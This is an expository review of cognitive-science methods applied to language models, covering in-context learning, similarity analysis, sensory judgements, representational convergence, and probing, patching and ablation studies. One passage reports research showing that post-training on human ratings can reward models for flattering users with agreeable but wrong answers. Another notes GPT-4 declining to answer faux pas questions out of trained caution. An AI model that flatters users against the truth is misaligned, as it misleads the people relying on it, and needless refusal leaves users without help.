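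*How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes Stephanie Chan's explanation of how in-context learning arises. Language contains many rare words, too many to memorise easily, and a rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. A network predicting such text therefore benefits from learning from the current document. Chan and colleagues trained networks on artificial data, varied these two properties, and found that together they were enough to produce in-context learning.

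Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why networks sometimes learn a general method and sometimes memorise. In one experiment, they trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of ball types. A memorising predictor works out which of the known urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor assumes that any mixture is possible and relies on the proportions seen so far.

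Suppose training used one urn that was 80% red and another that was 20% red, and the network is then shown three red balls and one blue. The memorising predictor gives a 0.76 probability that the next ball is red, and the generalising predictor gives 0.67. If the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, the generalising predictor will approach 0.60 as more balls are drawn, while the memorising predictor will settle near 0.80.

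With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better, but a list of urns is more complex than one general rule, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The explanation can be put as an equation:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

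N is the amount of training. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted only three constants: α, γ and another that sets how heavily complexity counts. As N grows, the first term overtakes the second and the network switches to memorising.

The equation accurately predicted the transformers' outputs without using their weights. In the urn experiments, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.97. The equation also predicted that the time before the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of urns. The experiments confirmed this, although the last two observed switches deviated from the predicted times.

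Predictions like these help to answer a criticism that Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made of Bayesian psychology in 2012, that a theorist who is free to choose the prior can make almost any behaviour look ideal. Three constants shared across 11 training runs leave the theorist much less freedom. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings where two strategies explained nearly everything. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks that moved between four strategies, depending on how varied the data was and how long they were trained.

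It is also unclear how far the account extends to large language models. A Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift, on average, when it adds its own predicted data to its evidence, because it has learned nothing new. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments in which large models' predictions did drift. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with GPT in a game of inferring a rule from example numbers. A model that included a prior and averaged over possible rules described people best, while GPT's answers depended more on the likelihood than on the prior. GPT-4, however, had relied too much on its prior when decoding ciphers. Calling a model Bayesian therefore explains little unless the researcher also specifies the prior and the task.

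### What the objective leaves open

A popular argument about language models goes further than any of these analyses: developers train the models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all they do, and therefore they can't reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a person doing long division is only reproducing, because natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants.

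McCoy and colleagues avoid the fallacy. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they find it remarkable that a text predictor can decode rot-13 at all. To predict what follows "17 + 34 =" across many documents, a network has to get the sums right. It may do so by memorising answers or by learning to add, and the training objective rewards both equally.

An objective can't determine which solution a network will learn, because many solutions fit any finite set of data. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) imagine a learner who is told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to suggest another valid string. One learner might offer "3,4 -> 5", continuing along the number line, and another might offer "3,4 -> 3", which shares more characters with the example. Their answers differ because of their inductive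 biases, the tendencies to prefer some solutions to others. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict which solution a network would learn because they also assumed one such bias, a preference for simplicity. In the cipher experiments, Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts that GPT-4 failed on, although both were pretrained to predict text.

Another problem is that an analysis of the pretraining task can miss the effects of post-training. GPT-4 lost marks on the faux pas test by declining to guess what a speaker knew, which Strachan and colleagues attributed to training for caution. Analysing next-token prediction would not have revealed this effect, and the amount of training is a poor guide to its influence. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their first analysis, reasoning that pretraining takes up much more of a model's training and probably shapes it more. After testing o1, they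 concluded that a complete analysis has to cover every kind of optimisation applied to a system.

That removes part of the method's original advantage. The pretraining loss has an exact formula, but the score in post-training often depends on people's preferences, which nobody can write down exactly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings is rewarded for flattery as well, though its developers may have wanted to reward helpfulness. Companies also keep many details of post-training private, so outsiders often have to infer the goal from the same behaviour they wanted it to explain.

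Biologists also face this difficulty. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised their colleagues for inventing a problem that a trait solved and offering the story as an explanation. A trait may instead be a by-product of something else, or an inheritance from ancestors who lived differently. McCoy and colleagues give the example of lower back pain, which people suffer partly because their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

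Researchers can test whether a small network's behaviour depends on its data or objective by changing either one and training the network again, as Chan did with rare words and Wurgaft and colleagues did with urns. Biologists can seldom repeat the evolution of a species under different conditions to see whether a trait would still appear.

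## Comparing minds and networks by similarity, including for things a network never sensed

Psychologists can study how people represent colours by asking them which colours look alike, without working out what problem colour vision evolved to solve. They can then compare the structure of one person's answers with the structure of another's, or with patterns of activity in a brain or a network. They can make the same comparison with a language model, even for colours, tastes and other things it has only read about.

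### From similarity judgements to a map

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of similarities into a map. Suppose we know the distance between every pair of ten towns but have lost the atlas. We could stick ten pins in a board at random and keep moving them to reduce the total mismatch:

mismatch = sum over all pairs of (distance on the board − distance in the table)²

When the mismatch is close to zero, the pins show how the towns are laid out but not which way is north, because rotating the board or viewing it in a mirror leaves every distance the same.

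Psychologists can make a map from people's similarity judgements. If a participant rates the similarity of two colours from 0 to 1, subtracting the rating from 1 gives a distance, and a computer then arranges the colours to match these distances as closely as possible. People find violet and red fairly similar, even though they are at opposite ends of the spectrum, so the colours form a wheel. If no flat arrangement fits well, the researcher can allow a third dimension. Musical notes, for example, form a helix. Notes sound less alike as they get further apart in pitch, except that notes an octave apart sound especially alike, so each turn of the helix brings a note back above the same note in the octave below.

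### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, by the distances between patterns of activity within each. A researcher shows both systems the same items, records each system's pattern of activity for each item, and calculates the distance between every two patterns within each system. The researcher then correlates the two tables of distances. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing distances makes it unnecessary to decide which neurons correspond to which units, a step that comparing the activity directly would require.

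Suppose each system has two units, whose activity in response to three pictures is as follows:

| Picture | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Dog | (5, 0) | (11, 4) |
| Truck | (0, 10) | (0, 6) |

No unit in A behaves like a unit in B. But the distance between cat and dog is 5 in system A and √(3² + 4²) = 5 in system B, and the other distances match too:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
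|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 5 |
| Cat and truck | 10 | 10 |
| Dog and truck | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The correlation between the tables is 1. It would still be 1 if every distance in B were twice as large, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. *The topology of representational geometry* traces the idea to Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who called such a match a second-order isomorphism. The match is between relations, so the individual states need not resemble each other.

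Three distances are too few to support any conclusion, since an unrelated system would put them in the same order one time in six. Real studies use more items. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared human and monkey brains using 92 images, which form 4,186 pairs. The tables can also show which differences a system registers. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that large distances between houses and faces indicate that a group of neurons is sensitive to that distinction.

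### What text reveals about the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, tastes, spoken consonants and timbres (the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute). They described the stimuli in text, giving colours as web codes such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, so that the model would answer with a number on the right scale. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair.

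GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colours and 0.57 for consonants. GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Some of the lower figures partly reflect disagreement among people. When the researchers split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants. For pitch and consonants, GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It could not have memorised those human ratings, because they were new.

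Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel, and GPT-3's pitch ratings produced the helix. The researchers had first averaged the pitch ratings across all pairs separated by the same interval. The averaging made the helix more regular but could not have created the jump in similarity at the octave.

The models may have worked out some of these answers from the descriptions. A colour code lists the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen mixes. Engineers based this format on human colour vision, so similar colours tend to have similar codes. The loudness tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and anyone who knows each tone's decibel level can put them in order without hearing them. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios, as a music textbook would. These doubts do not undermine Marjieh and colleagues' conclusion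 that the correlations set a lower bound on how much information about perception a learner can extract from language.

The language of the question also matters. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). When asked in Russian to name 330 colours, GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 of them and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The colour codes were the same as in the English version, so the difference between GPT-4's Russian and English answers came from the language.

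### Ratings of sensory and bodily experience

A model might represent how colours relate to one another but not how much sight or touch contributes to people's concept of a flower. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people who had rated about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about sensing or moving. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by using a part of the body, such as the legs. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

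The researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people, and how well those people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
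| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Comparing concepts on one dimension at a time can be misleading. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. Xu and colleagues therefore also used representational similarity analysis, which combines the dimensions. The GPT models resembled people slightly less on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and much less on the motor ones. The Google models did about equally badly on the sensory and motor dimensions.

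The models and people answered slightly different questions. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced something through a sense or an action, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. The ratings therefore show how well a model predicts people's reports, which it could do without having the sense, just as someone born without a sense of smell could predict that people experience roses by smelling them.

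Images seemed to help the models match people's ratings. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with people's ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The later paper compared how much the models improved on each dimension with how closely people's ratings on that dimension followed their visual ratings. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

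However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved by about the same amount on colour, pitch, taste and consonants, which suggests that it benefited from better training on text. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. Testing the effect of images properly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

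Later studies found that the gap depends on the test. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models came closer to people, although GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improves its other ratings. Such training provides no sensations, so poor ratings don't simply reflect missing senses. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used a more open task that had 21 models produce properties of abstract concepts. It found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's, although related studies have found that models can approximate people's ratings of emotional and sensory qualities.

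People who were born blind also learn about colour largely from language. Judy Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in similar ways. For example, both groups expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned how colour works better than they had learned the colours of particular things.

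A language model is a poor stand-in for a blind person, though. A blind person may have peeled and eaten a banana, and has encountered far less text than the model. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take a person 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A text-only model also learns from writers who can see. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that if language already contains rich sensory information, the boundary between linguistic and sensory knowledge blurs.

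### Do networks converge on one structure?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, comparing text and photographs to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, which are all its prisoners see of the real world. In their experiments, the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled an image network's representations of the matching pictures.

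Their explanation is that different kinds of data record the same events. They measure how strongly two events go together by:

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 2% and both together in 1%. If dogs and leads appeared independently, they would occur together in only 0.2% of scenes. The actual rate is 5 times that, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is about 1.6. If all pictures and texts recorded events perfectly, a network could learn the same table of these values from either. This is a strong assumption, since people often write about things that never happened.

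Larger networks can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. Some similarity measures give higher scores by chance to networks with more units in each layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then recalculated the best match many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded:

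calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and anything below the threshold counts as zero.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of image and language networks on 1,024 captioned pictures. A standard similarity measure based on all the items at once correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two networks share, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

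*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures differ in more than scale, because the one based on neighbours also ignores exact distances. The researchers devised a measure that ignores distances too but covers the whole set of items. It links the closest items first, skips any link between items that are already connected, and stops when everything is connected. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common, and it also tended to rise with the networks' ability. When the researchers required the lengths of the links to match closely as well, the trend flattened. More capable networks are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but not much more alike in the exact distances between them.

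Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure. Their claim is more modest than Huh's. They take no position on whether the shared structure is growing or accurate, and they reject the idea that it captures the fundamental nature of reality. For example, dragons don't exist, but the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters.

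One research group matched an image network's categories to a language model's words using only the relations within each set, and classified 51.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Other results are much weaker, such as a correlation of only about 0.09 between a language model's table of similarities and one based on the brain responses of people listening to stories.

### How similarity scores mislead

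A high similarity score may come from the researcher's choice of items. If every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, a system that recognises animals will produce much the same distances between photographs as one that recognises grass. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that similarities among the inputs can make even networks with random weights look alike, and proposes a correction that removes this influence. Shuffling the items, as Gröger and colleagues did, would not remove the influence, because the two systems are responding to the same items in related ways.

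A similarity score can also depend almost entirely on one feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one that depended on complicated combinations of inputs. It output both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in its activity just before the output, and the hard feature for about 5%.

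An invented example shows how this affects a comparison. Four items cover every combination of an easy and a hard feature, each either present or absent. In a network that uses both features, the easy one changes the activity by 10 and the hard one by 1, so the six distances between items are 1, 1, 10, 10, 10.05 and 10.05. These correlate at over 0.99 with the distances in a network that represents only the easy feature, and at −0.50 with those in a network that represents only the hard one. Someone who saw only these correlations would conclude that the first network ignores the hard feature, although reporting that feature is half of the network's task.

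Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Some networks that had learned only hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to others trained on the same hard tasks. The researchers give two main reasons. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the activity. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found similar effects when one feature was more common in the training data.

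This may explain why many different image networks match brain recordings about equally well. They could all share the simplest features with the brain and differ in the rest. Lampinen and colleagues also consider a more optimistic explanation, that brains and networks arrive at similar representations because only a limited range is efficient to compute or easy to learn.

Low similarity scores can also mislead. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that when the inputs are symmetrical, a network can represent them in several ways that work equally well but put different distances between the inputs. In some of their networks, the representation drifted from one of these ways to another during training, and the distances changed too.

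### From similar answers to the same process

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that comparisons between networks and brains often rest on invalid reasoning. The reasoning is that if a network works as the brain does, its outputs will resemble the brain's, and its outputs do resemble the brain's, so it works as the brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch show the same time, but that doesn't mean the watch contains a pendulum.

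Two systems can have matching similarity tables and still work differently. *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?* (Grant, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes simple networks that produce identical outputs from different internal representations, and others that have the same internal distances but compute different things. Researchers call a system degenerate when many different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. So although people and GPT-4 both made mistakes on altered false-belief stories, such as the one with a transparent bag, this doesn't show that they reasoned in the same way.

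One could reply that scientists rarely need a logically valid proof, and that a resemblance is still some evidence. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how much it is worth:

new odds of a shared process = old odds × P(resemblance | same process) / P(resemblance | different processes)

Suppose a mind and a network have a 0.9 probability of showing some resemblance if their processes are the same, and 0.6 if they differ. Finding the resemblance then multiplies the odds that the processes are the same by only 1.5. If the second probability were 0.05, it would multiply the odds by 18. A correlation between two similarity tables of animals and vehicles is probably closer to the first case, since almost any system that can tell animals from vehicles would produce it.

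Researchers can get stronger evidence by choosing tests on which the likely processes would give different results. Grant and colleagues recommend leaving some cases out of the training data and examining how each network handles them. Networks that performed identically on the original task may perform differently on these cases, because one has stored individual answers while another has learned a structure that transfers to new cases. Unusual shared errors also provide stronger evidence if other plausible processes would not produce them.

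Experimenters can also change the activity that seems to carry a feature and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this confirms only features that someone has already found, often with analyses that overlook weak ones. A strong intervention may also overwhelm another mechanism that normally contributes to the behaviour. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, so that researchers can see what the known features don't explain.

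### What a shared structure is about

Two systems that shared both a structure and a process might still represent different things. The distances in the worked example, 5, 10 and 11.2, could also be the kilometres between three villages. A colour wheel with perfectly even spacing could turn half-way round, exchanging red and green, without changing any distance. The human colour wheel is uneven, so a detailed table of distances would rule out most such exchanges. The table would then show which assignment of colours to states fits best, but it would take a further argument to establish that a good fit makes the states about colours. Some philosophers think that a correspondence of structure is enough, and others think that causes or history are also needed.

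*Symbols and grounding in large language models* takes the practical view that if the concepts of a model with senses don't measurably differ from those of a model without them, there is little reason to think that grounding matters to the questions under study. This is reasonable if the question is how well a model predicts human behaviour. But it leaves open what the model's states refer to, because two systems can behave alike while their states stand for different things.

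Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by noting that things people experience together also tend to occur together in what they write and photograph. On this account, a text-trained model has an indirect causal connection to the world, with people involved at every step. Ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths that people can see, usually from about eye level, and microphones and sound files suit human hearing. The structure might therefore belong to the world, to human experience of it, or to the recordings that people choose to make.

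Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by training networks on pictures, sounds and descriptions from a simulated world whose structure they had designed. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing human data with recordings from other primates. Such experiments could show where a shared structure comes from. But if a language model and a sighted person arrange colours in the same wheel, the model's states could still be about colours, about people's experience of colours, or only about how people use colour words.

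## Recording from units and intervening on them

Similarity scores compare whole patterns of activity, so they can't show what any one part of a network does. Neuroscientists study the parts of a brain in stages. They find out what single cells respond to, read information from many cells at once, silence or stimulate cells to see what changes, and then try to infer a mechanism from the results. The same experiments are much easier on a network whose weights are available. Each stage supports a stronger conclusion than the one before, and researchers often draw conclusions that would need evidence from a later stage.

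### What units respond to

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in a cat's visual cortex that fired when a bar of light appeared at a particular angle. Neuroscientists plot a cell's activity against a property such as angle and call the graph a tuning curve. Anyone with access to a network can draw one for any of its units.

A tuning curve shows that a unit's activity varies with a property across the inputs tested, but not that the unit's function is to detect that property. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that single units often respond to several kinds of thing, in brains as well as in networks. A unit that looks like a dog detector might also respond to car wheels, and the experimenter would miss this if none of the test inputs contained wheels. Strong tuning doesn't make a unit important, either. Hu, Jiang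 and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which a unit's selectivity sometimes poorly predicted how much the network's performance depended on that unit.

Information can also be spread across units that are uninformative individually. Suppose two units respond to four sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Subject | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − Unit 2 |
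|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singular | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | Singular | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | Plural | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | Plural | 6 | 7 | −1 |

No cut-off on either unit's activation alone separates singular from plural subjects, but the difference between the two activations separates them perfectly. In decoding, or probing, researchers train a simple classifier to find combinations like this one. They keep it simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer from the raw words, even if the network had not.

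Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues describe an example from human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the object. Networks can likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy may not reflect how much the network's behaviour depends on the decoded information.

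### Removing and replacing activity

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activity that carries it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give an example about grammar. After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should expect "are" rather than "is". Its score on this task is:

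score = P(plural verbs) − P(singular verbs)

In patching, the researcher first runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and saves the activity. She then runs it on "The keys on the cabinet", but replaces one component's activity with the saved version. If the score falls, the component passes on information that affects the choice of verb. That information is probably about grammatical number, since the two inputs differ only in whether "key" is singular or plural.

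Ablation removes a component's activity, usually by setting its output to zero, and the use of zero makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a unit's output is always between 49 and 51. The output carries very little information, but the later layers have learned to work with a value near 50. Setting it to zero gives them an input unlike any in training, and the model may produce nonsense. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem. Patching largely avoids it, because the replacement is a value the component actually produces.

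Even a careful intervention shows only that a component matters, not what it does. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out in 1961 that removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but nobody would conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a component is thought to perform, then predicting which later activity should change after an intervention and which should stay the same.

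### Recovery after damage

Male zebra finches recover their learned songs within days of permanent damage to a brain region called Nif. But when Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced Nif in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, the song deteriorated badly. They found that silencing Nif disrupts HVC, another song region, which normally receives signals from Nif. After permanent damage, HVC's activity gradually returned to normal, and so did the song. HVC could evidently support the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input, so the effect of silencing Nif is not enough to show that the song depends on it.

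Setting a unit to zero can mislead in the same way, by disrupting layers that could have done the task without that unit. The finches' recovery exposed the mistake, but a network with fixed weights doesn't readjust, so an experimenter could see a similar recovery only by training the damaged network further.

Networks can also mislead in the opposite direction, because later components may compensate for an ablation immediately. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by removing attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. A head can directly raise the score that the model gives to the correct next token. If no later component reacts to the loss of the head, removing it should lower the score by the same amount. Any shortfall is self-repair:

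self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who saw only the drop of 0.2 would underestimate how much the head normally contributes.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. A routine step that rescales a layer's total activity to a standard size explains part of the effect, possibly 30%. Removing one contribution shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes another cause. In GPT-2 Small, some heads copy a name from earlier in the text, and certain later heads lower the scores of names that have already been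 copied. When the researchers removed the copying heads, the later heads suppressed less. Neither process requires the network to detect that anything is missing.

Removing parts one at a time can also miss a component that has a substitute. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques in animals, gives the example of two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Permanently destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

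Combining interventions can show how parts are organised, which can't be learned from the role of each part alone. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Each half could therefore hold the movement plan on its own and restore it in the other.

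### Double dissociation

Suppose a patient with brain damage can name tools but not animals. Animals may be harder to name, so that any damage affects them first. A second patient who can name animals but not tools rules out this explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation, and traditionally infer from it that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate parts of the brain.

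Inferring separate modules from a double dissociation assumes that the mind has separable parts, and that damage to one leaves the others working much as before. The connectionist reading network that Plaut and Shallice damaged is a counterexample. Lesions to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe lesions to the connections that helped the network settle on a meaning had the opposite effect. Yet the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words, and every word used both sets of connections. David Plaut concluded in 1995 that a double dissociation can occur without separate modules.

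Double dissociations in language models also depend on how researchers choose the units to remove. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an attempt to find separate units for Chinese and English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but removing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Even so, the damage shifted towards the targeted language in all 17. Both results would hold if, for example, removing the Chinese units raised the loss by 2.0 on Chinese and 0.5 on English, while removing the English units raised it by 1.0 on both. The choice of units would matter in that case, but there would be no double dissociation.

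When the researchers then changed how they measured a unit's importance, the pattern changed too. The only conclusion that still held was that most models have some units that matter more for one language than for another.

The best-known contrast in neuropsychology is between Broca's aphasia, in which people speak haltingly and with broken grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently but often make little sense. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for sets of attention heads whose removal would produce each pattern. They trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. The classifier also learned to recognise the garbled text of a broken model, which earlier methods had often produced.

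To find a lesion, the researchers removed each head separately and ranked the heads by how aphasic the classifier judged the result. They then added heads to the lesion in that order until the classifier gave the intended type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, and restored every head they could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. Experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

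But the heads removed to produce different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, so the lesions don't reveal separate parts for grammar and meaning. The search also selected lesions whose effects resembled aphasia, so its success shows only that some damage can produce the symptoms. That is a much weaker result than showing that a model is organised like a brain.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged chosen parts of language models and described the resulting symptoms. Damaging the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each token separately, tended to produce vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt. Damaging attention produced different symptoms. The researchers don't claim that either kind of damage gives a model clinical aphasia.

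### Looking for a language network

The brain areas that process language vary slightly in location from person to person, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a test called a localiser. They scan the person reading sentences and lists of non-words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. Damage to these areas can severely impair language while leaving arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind largely intact.

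In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to 18 language models. They recorded every unit's output after each layer for 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 words or non-words long, and ranked the units by how reliably they responded more to the sentences. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 131,072 units (4,096 in each of 32 layers), and the top 1% made up its "language network".

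The researchers then set the selected units to zero in ten of the models. Removing 0.125% of a model's units substantially lowered its scores on tests of grammar and language understanding (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations). Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect (0.1). Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral 7B did the same with 1% of its units removed at random, but without its language units it wrote "fool" over and over.

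Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation for the damage. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and merely rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. They suspect that the localiser selected such units. Even a few of them could explain the result, because setting them to zero would do far more harm than removing typical units at random. The localiser could have included some without favouring large activations. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between conditions by its variability, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would not change its rank. A better control group would consist of units with equally large activations and no preference for sentences.

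AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the units responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, and predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did. These results support the claim that the units are tuned to language, but they don't explain why removing the units did so much damage. Unlike people with aphasia, a model without its language units can't do any other task, because it receives every task in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between language and thought found in the brain is therefore not evident in the models.

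Localisers for other abilities worked less well. The researchers looked for theory-of-mind units by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs, which also misrepresent the world but involve no mind. They looked for units for demanding reasoning by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic. Removing the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in four of ten models, and removing the reasoning units did so in three.

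Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on 16 models with up to 90 billion weights. They used two controls, random units and the units least active during the task. Removing the selected units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the controls, and on a mathematics test, removing the least active units lowered scores the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected with arithmetic problems lowered scores more than removing those selected with stories about beliefs.

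*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives a more positive result for 20 models. Removing theory-of-mind units generally impaired the models' grasp of implied meaning more than removing the least active units did, as expected if the two abilities share units. But given Jamaa and colleagues' results, this comparison doesn't show that the units are specific to social reasoning.

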